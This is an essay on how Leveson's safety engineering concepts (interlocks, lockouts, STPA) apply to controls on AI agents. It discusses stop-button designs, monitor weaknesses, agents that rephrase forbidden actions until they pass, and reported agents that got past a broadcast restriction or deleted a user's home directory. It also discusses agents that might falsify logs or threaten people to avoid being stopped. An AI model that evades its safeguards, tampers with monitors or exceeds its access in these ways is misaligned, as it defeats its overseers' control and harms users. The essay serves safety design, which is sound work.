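Leveson also warns that a monitor and the device it monitors can be built on the same wrong assumption, even if they have no parts in common. At Warsaw, a second computer with the same definition of a landing would have produced the same result as the first, and the spoilers would have stayed closed. A monitor that used different evidence might have detected the landing. For example, the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read between 0 and 2 feet throughout the nine seconds before the left wheels touched down.

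## How have these ideas been applied to limits on AI, and does the comparison hold?

Works on AI rarely cite *Safeware* directly or discuss interlocks, lockouts and lockins together. They more often draw on Leveson's later book, *Engineering a Safer World*, and its method of hazard analysis. Others start from general safety standards, or use a word such as "interlock" in its ordinary engineering sense.

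### Lessons from Leveson's later work

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from the later book to AI. The first is that reliable components do not make a system safe. Suppose a developer removes bias, by some statistical measure, from software that predicts crime. Police who already patrol some neighborhoods more heavily will still make more arrests there, and the developer may train the next version on those arrests. Someone who examines only the model will miss this hazard. Dobbe therefore wants designers to look for hazards in the whole system, including the people who use it, and to eliminate them there.

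Dobbe also considers it dangerous to rely on the model alone to meet safety constraints, because training makes unsafe outputs less likely without ruling them out. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's automated system could not identify the truck. Dobbe suggests either making such predictable situations detectable or using the vision system only where its errors cannot create a hazard, and the second option amounts to a lockout.

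Two recent studies use Leveson's later method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to examine loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Analysts using STPA ask how each command could be unsafe, as in the example of the tile-processing robot. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that the theory behind STPA already treats safety problems as losses of control, because such problems arise when a controller fails to keep a system within its safety constraints. They leave aside alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, and consider it an open question whether their framework would work for AI with general or superhuman intelligence.

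In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analyzed an imaginary AI company whose coding agents (AI systems that take actions, such as running programs) can change the company's own software. They based the company's safeguards on public documents, so their results are possible hazards, not observed ones. For example, a command to stop an agent could come too late because an alert is waiting in a queue or the company's procedures are slow. Interlocks that stop a machine can also fail by acting too late. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described monitoring that reviews an agent's session only after it ends.

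Carlucci and colleagues also found that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand the deployment of an AI system but nobody who can reduce it. Companies may have such a person without saying so in their frameworks. If they have nobody in that role, they have broken Leveson's rule that safe states should be easy to enter.

### Holtman's interlocks

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, designed interlocks for hypothetical agents that match or exceed human intelligence. Holtman defines an interlock as a mechanism that stops a machine when certain conditions are met, which is narrower than Leveson's definition. The agent stops for good if any of three conditions holds:

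stop if the button is pressed, or t > T_max, or U > U_max

The first condition is an ordinary emergency stop button. The second stops the agent after a fixed time, in case its overseers can no longer act. In the third, U is the total reward the agent expects, which Holtman treats as a measure of its power. This condition is meant for an agent that improves too quickly for people to press the button in time.

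An agent that tries to maximize its reward would normally have a reason to keep people from stopping it. In Holtman's design, the agent plans its actions using a model of the world without the interlocks. In that model, pressing the stop button has no effect on the agent, so it gains nothing directly by keeping people from pressing it. The agent then carries out the same action in the real world, where the button works. Leveson describes incorrect process models as a common cause of accidents, but here the designer makes the model incorrect on purpose.

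Holtman found gaps in this design. An agent rewarded for making paperclips might plan to threaten people until they help. If its model predicts that people are more likely to give in when they can't reach the stop button, the agent has an indirect reason to block the button. The agent could also damage an interlock by accident, through a learning error or a random action. And if it builds a second agent, stopping the first will not stop the second. Holtman concluded that no mechanism can provably remove all the risk and that a powerful agent needs several redundant ones.

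### Controls inside and outside the model

AI companies use the word "guardrails" for many kinds of controls. *AI Guardrails*, a white paper by John McDermid and colleagues at the University of York, proposes a more specific, five-tier hierarchy of risk controls (University of York, *New white paper*, December 20, 2024). It distinguishes extrinsic controls, which act from outside the AI model, from intrinsic ones inside it. For example, a separate device that stops a drone from flying beyond a boundary would be extrinsic, while training that discourages sudden dose changes in software that recommends drug doses for sepsis would be intrinsic. The hierarchy generally favors controls outside the model, although McDermid and colleagues doubt whether the third and fourth tiers are in the right order.

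*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite order for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. It starts from the three steps in ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. It puts changes to the training data and the model before safeguards around the model, since guards can fail and people can bypass them. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) also used the three steps to interpret a draft of the EU's AI law.

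Leveson's ranking helps explain this disagreement, because it separates two kinds of change inside a model. If developers remove dangerous knowledge from the training data and the model never acquires it, they have eliminated a hazard, which ranks above adding an external barrier. If they train a model not to use knowledge it has, they have only made the hazard less likely. That ranks on the same level as a barrier and may be harder to test.

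External controls are just as varied. Disconnecting an agent from a network can eliminate a hazard, a permission check can make one less likely, a monitor can stop an agent that has begun to do something dangerous, and backups can limit the damage. A designer needs to know both where a control sits (York's distinction) and what it does in the course of events (Leveson's levels).

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) discusses a set of safety arguments that fits Leveson's ranking better. Developers might argue that a model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, that existing controls would prevent one, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one. The first argument corresponds to elimination, the second covers external barriers and monitors, and the third depends on the model's own behavior.

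McDermid and colleagues also stress that the right control depends on where people use a system. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail residents. In a factory, the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before maintenance, which resembles lockout in workplace safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, likewise urge engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" and not just "safe AI".

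### Which limits resemble which devices?

Leveson counts limits on what a program may do as lockouts. Her 1986 survey already proposed limiting software's authority and having people confirm hazardous actions. The other matches in this table are an interpretation, since writers on AI rarely use her terms for these limits.

| Limit on an AI agent | Closest device | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to make payments | Lockout | Keeps the agent out of a state that designers consider dangerous |
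| List of forbidden commands | Lockout | Blocks the commands on the list |
| Sandbox, an isolated place to run software | Lockin | Keeps the agent's actions inside a safe area |
| List of permitted commands | Lockin | Blocks every command not on the list |
| Human approval before an irreversible act | Interlock | Allows the act only after someone approves it |

The usual trade-off between lockouts and lockins applies to the two lists, and it matters most for agents that can write their own programs. Carlucci and colleagues assume a compromise in which the agent can run listed commands freely and usually needs approval for anything else. The list of permitted commands is the lockin, and the approval step is an interlock that allows exceptions one command at a time.

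A framework in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* also focuses on limits outside the AI system. It is based on where people deploy the system, what the system can affect and what permissions it has, so it largely avoids the difficult question of what the system is capable of.

Laboratories that let AI agents operate scientific instruments come closest to Leveson's examples. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating such an agent as a fallible operator. Because the agent may misread written limits on movement or radiation exposure, the paper recommends enforcing them in the instrument's built-in software or control system where possible. It also recommends a common lock for every route by which an agent, a person or a script can change the instrument's state. The tile-processing robot needed the same kind of lock for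 its controllers.

Human approval is a weak interlock if it shows only that someone clicked a button. Carlucci and colleagues note that reviewers read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code, so they tend to check whether the code fits the explanation. This resembles the misleading indicator light for the Air Force relief valve. A better interlock would show the reviewer what the proposed action would do, using information from a source the agent does not control. The approval should also expire, as any other command should.

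A check that approves one step at a time can miss a harmful plan. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) describes "mosaic" actions, in which steps that look harmless separately add up to something forbidden, such as a cyberattack. An interlock needs a record of earlier steps to stop them. The paper suggests having a separate agent watch the whole plan, but that agent may share the weaknesses of the one it watches.

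### Are Claude's hard constraints lockouts?

Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude, which explains how Claude should behave and why, includes a short list of hard constraints. These are things Claude should never do, such as help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties. They resemble lockouts because they rule out actions regardless of the arguments for them. They restrict only Claude's own actions, so Claude can always satisfy all of them at once by refusing.

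However, Anthropic trains these constraints into the model. A fence works whatever the person approaching it intends, whereas a trained constraint works only if the training succeeded and the model detects that the constraint applies. Hard constraints count as hazard reduction but are not barriers like Leveson's devices. A separate filter that blocks dangerous outputs is closer to a lockout, because it can still work when the model's training fails.

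### Agents that act on their own safeguards

Unlike a blade behind a fence, a capable AI agent might look for gaps in the controls around it. A researcher at the Future of Life Foundation, who previously modeled loss of control for the UK government, raised this problem in a 2026 essay on Leveson's later book, arguing that AI can act on any level of the system that is supposed to control it. An agent could, for example, falsify the logs its operator relies on or influence the politicians who write the rules, so designers have to plan for an opponent as well as for failures.

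An agent may bypass a safeguard because it gets in the way of a task, as the German workers did with machine guards, even if the agent isn't hostile. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, one participant described an agent in live use that spent nearly an hour trying to get past a restriction on broadcasting messages before it found a vulnerability and succeeded.

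A safeguard's low failure rate is misleading if an agent can keep trying to get past it. If a safeguard has a 1 percent chance of failing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. Bellay and colleagues warn that an agent may correctly reject a forbidden action at first, then rephrase it several times until it seems acceptable. A safeguard should therefore respond to repeated attempts by stopping the agent and alerting someone, rather than allowing easy retries as the Therac-25 did.

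One reply to the objection is to put the controls where the agent can't change them. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* recommends enforcing high-risk constraints outside the agent's instructions, by checking its requests to use tools, giving it only the access it needs, running it in a sandbox and requiring human authorization. A participant described thousands of agents that ran out of room for their instructions, lost them and deleted a user's home directory. An access restriction would still have applied after the instructions were lost. But a separate control is independent only if the agent can't alter it, disable it or supply the information it uses.

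Designers can also try to reduce the agent's motive to tamper. Holtman proposes capping the agent's reward so that it can never expect to gain more than some amount B by tampering. Sensors around the agent's computer trigger a penalty of 200 × B if they detect interference. Even if the agent expects only a 1 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty is 2 × B, which is more than it could gain. This works only if the agent predicts the consequences accurately and responds to rewards as its designers intended. Very large penalties could also lead it to build defenses around the sensors, which might endanger bystanders.

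With several layers of safeguards, getting past one is less likely to cause an accident. McDermid and colleagues suggest that where a harm would be severe, developers could count each activation of a safeguard as an incident, and so set targets for near misses rather than disasters. But the layers may weaken together. In the company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, the same policies determine the agents' permissions, the code reviews and the monitor's alert thresholds. If pressure to work faster loosens all of them, the company has a common-cause failure even though no device has broken. The method behind this finding also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, and an agent that was could look for a weakness the layers share.

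The remaining option is to move up the ranking and remove the agent's access. For example, a company could evaluate its agents without live internet access. The agents then couldn't act on real websites, however good they were at getting around restrictions, but some evaluations would be less realistic. Having no connection at all eliminates the hazard for those evaluations, whereas using software to block a working connection only adds another lockout, which the agent may be able to bypass.
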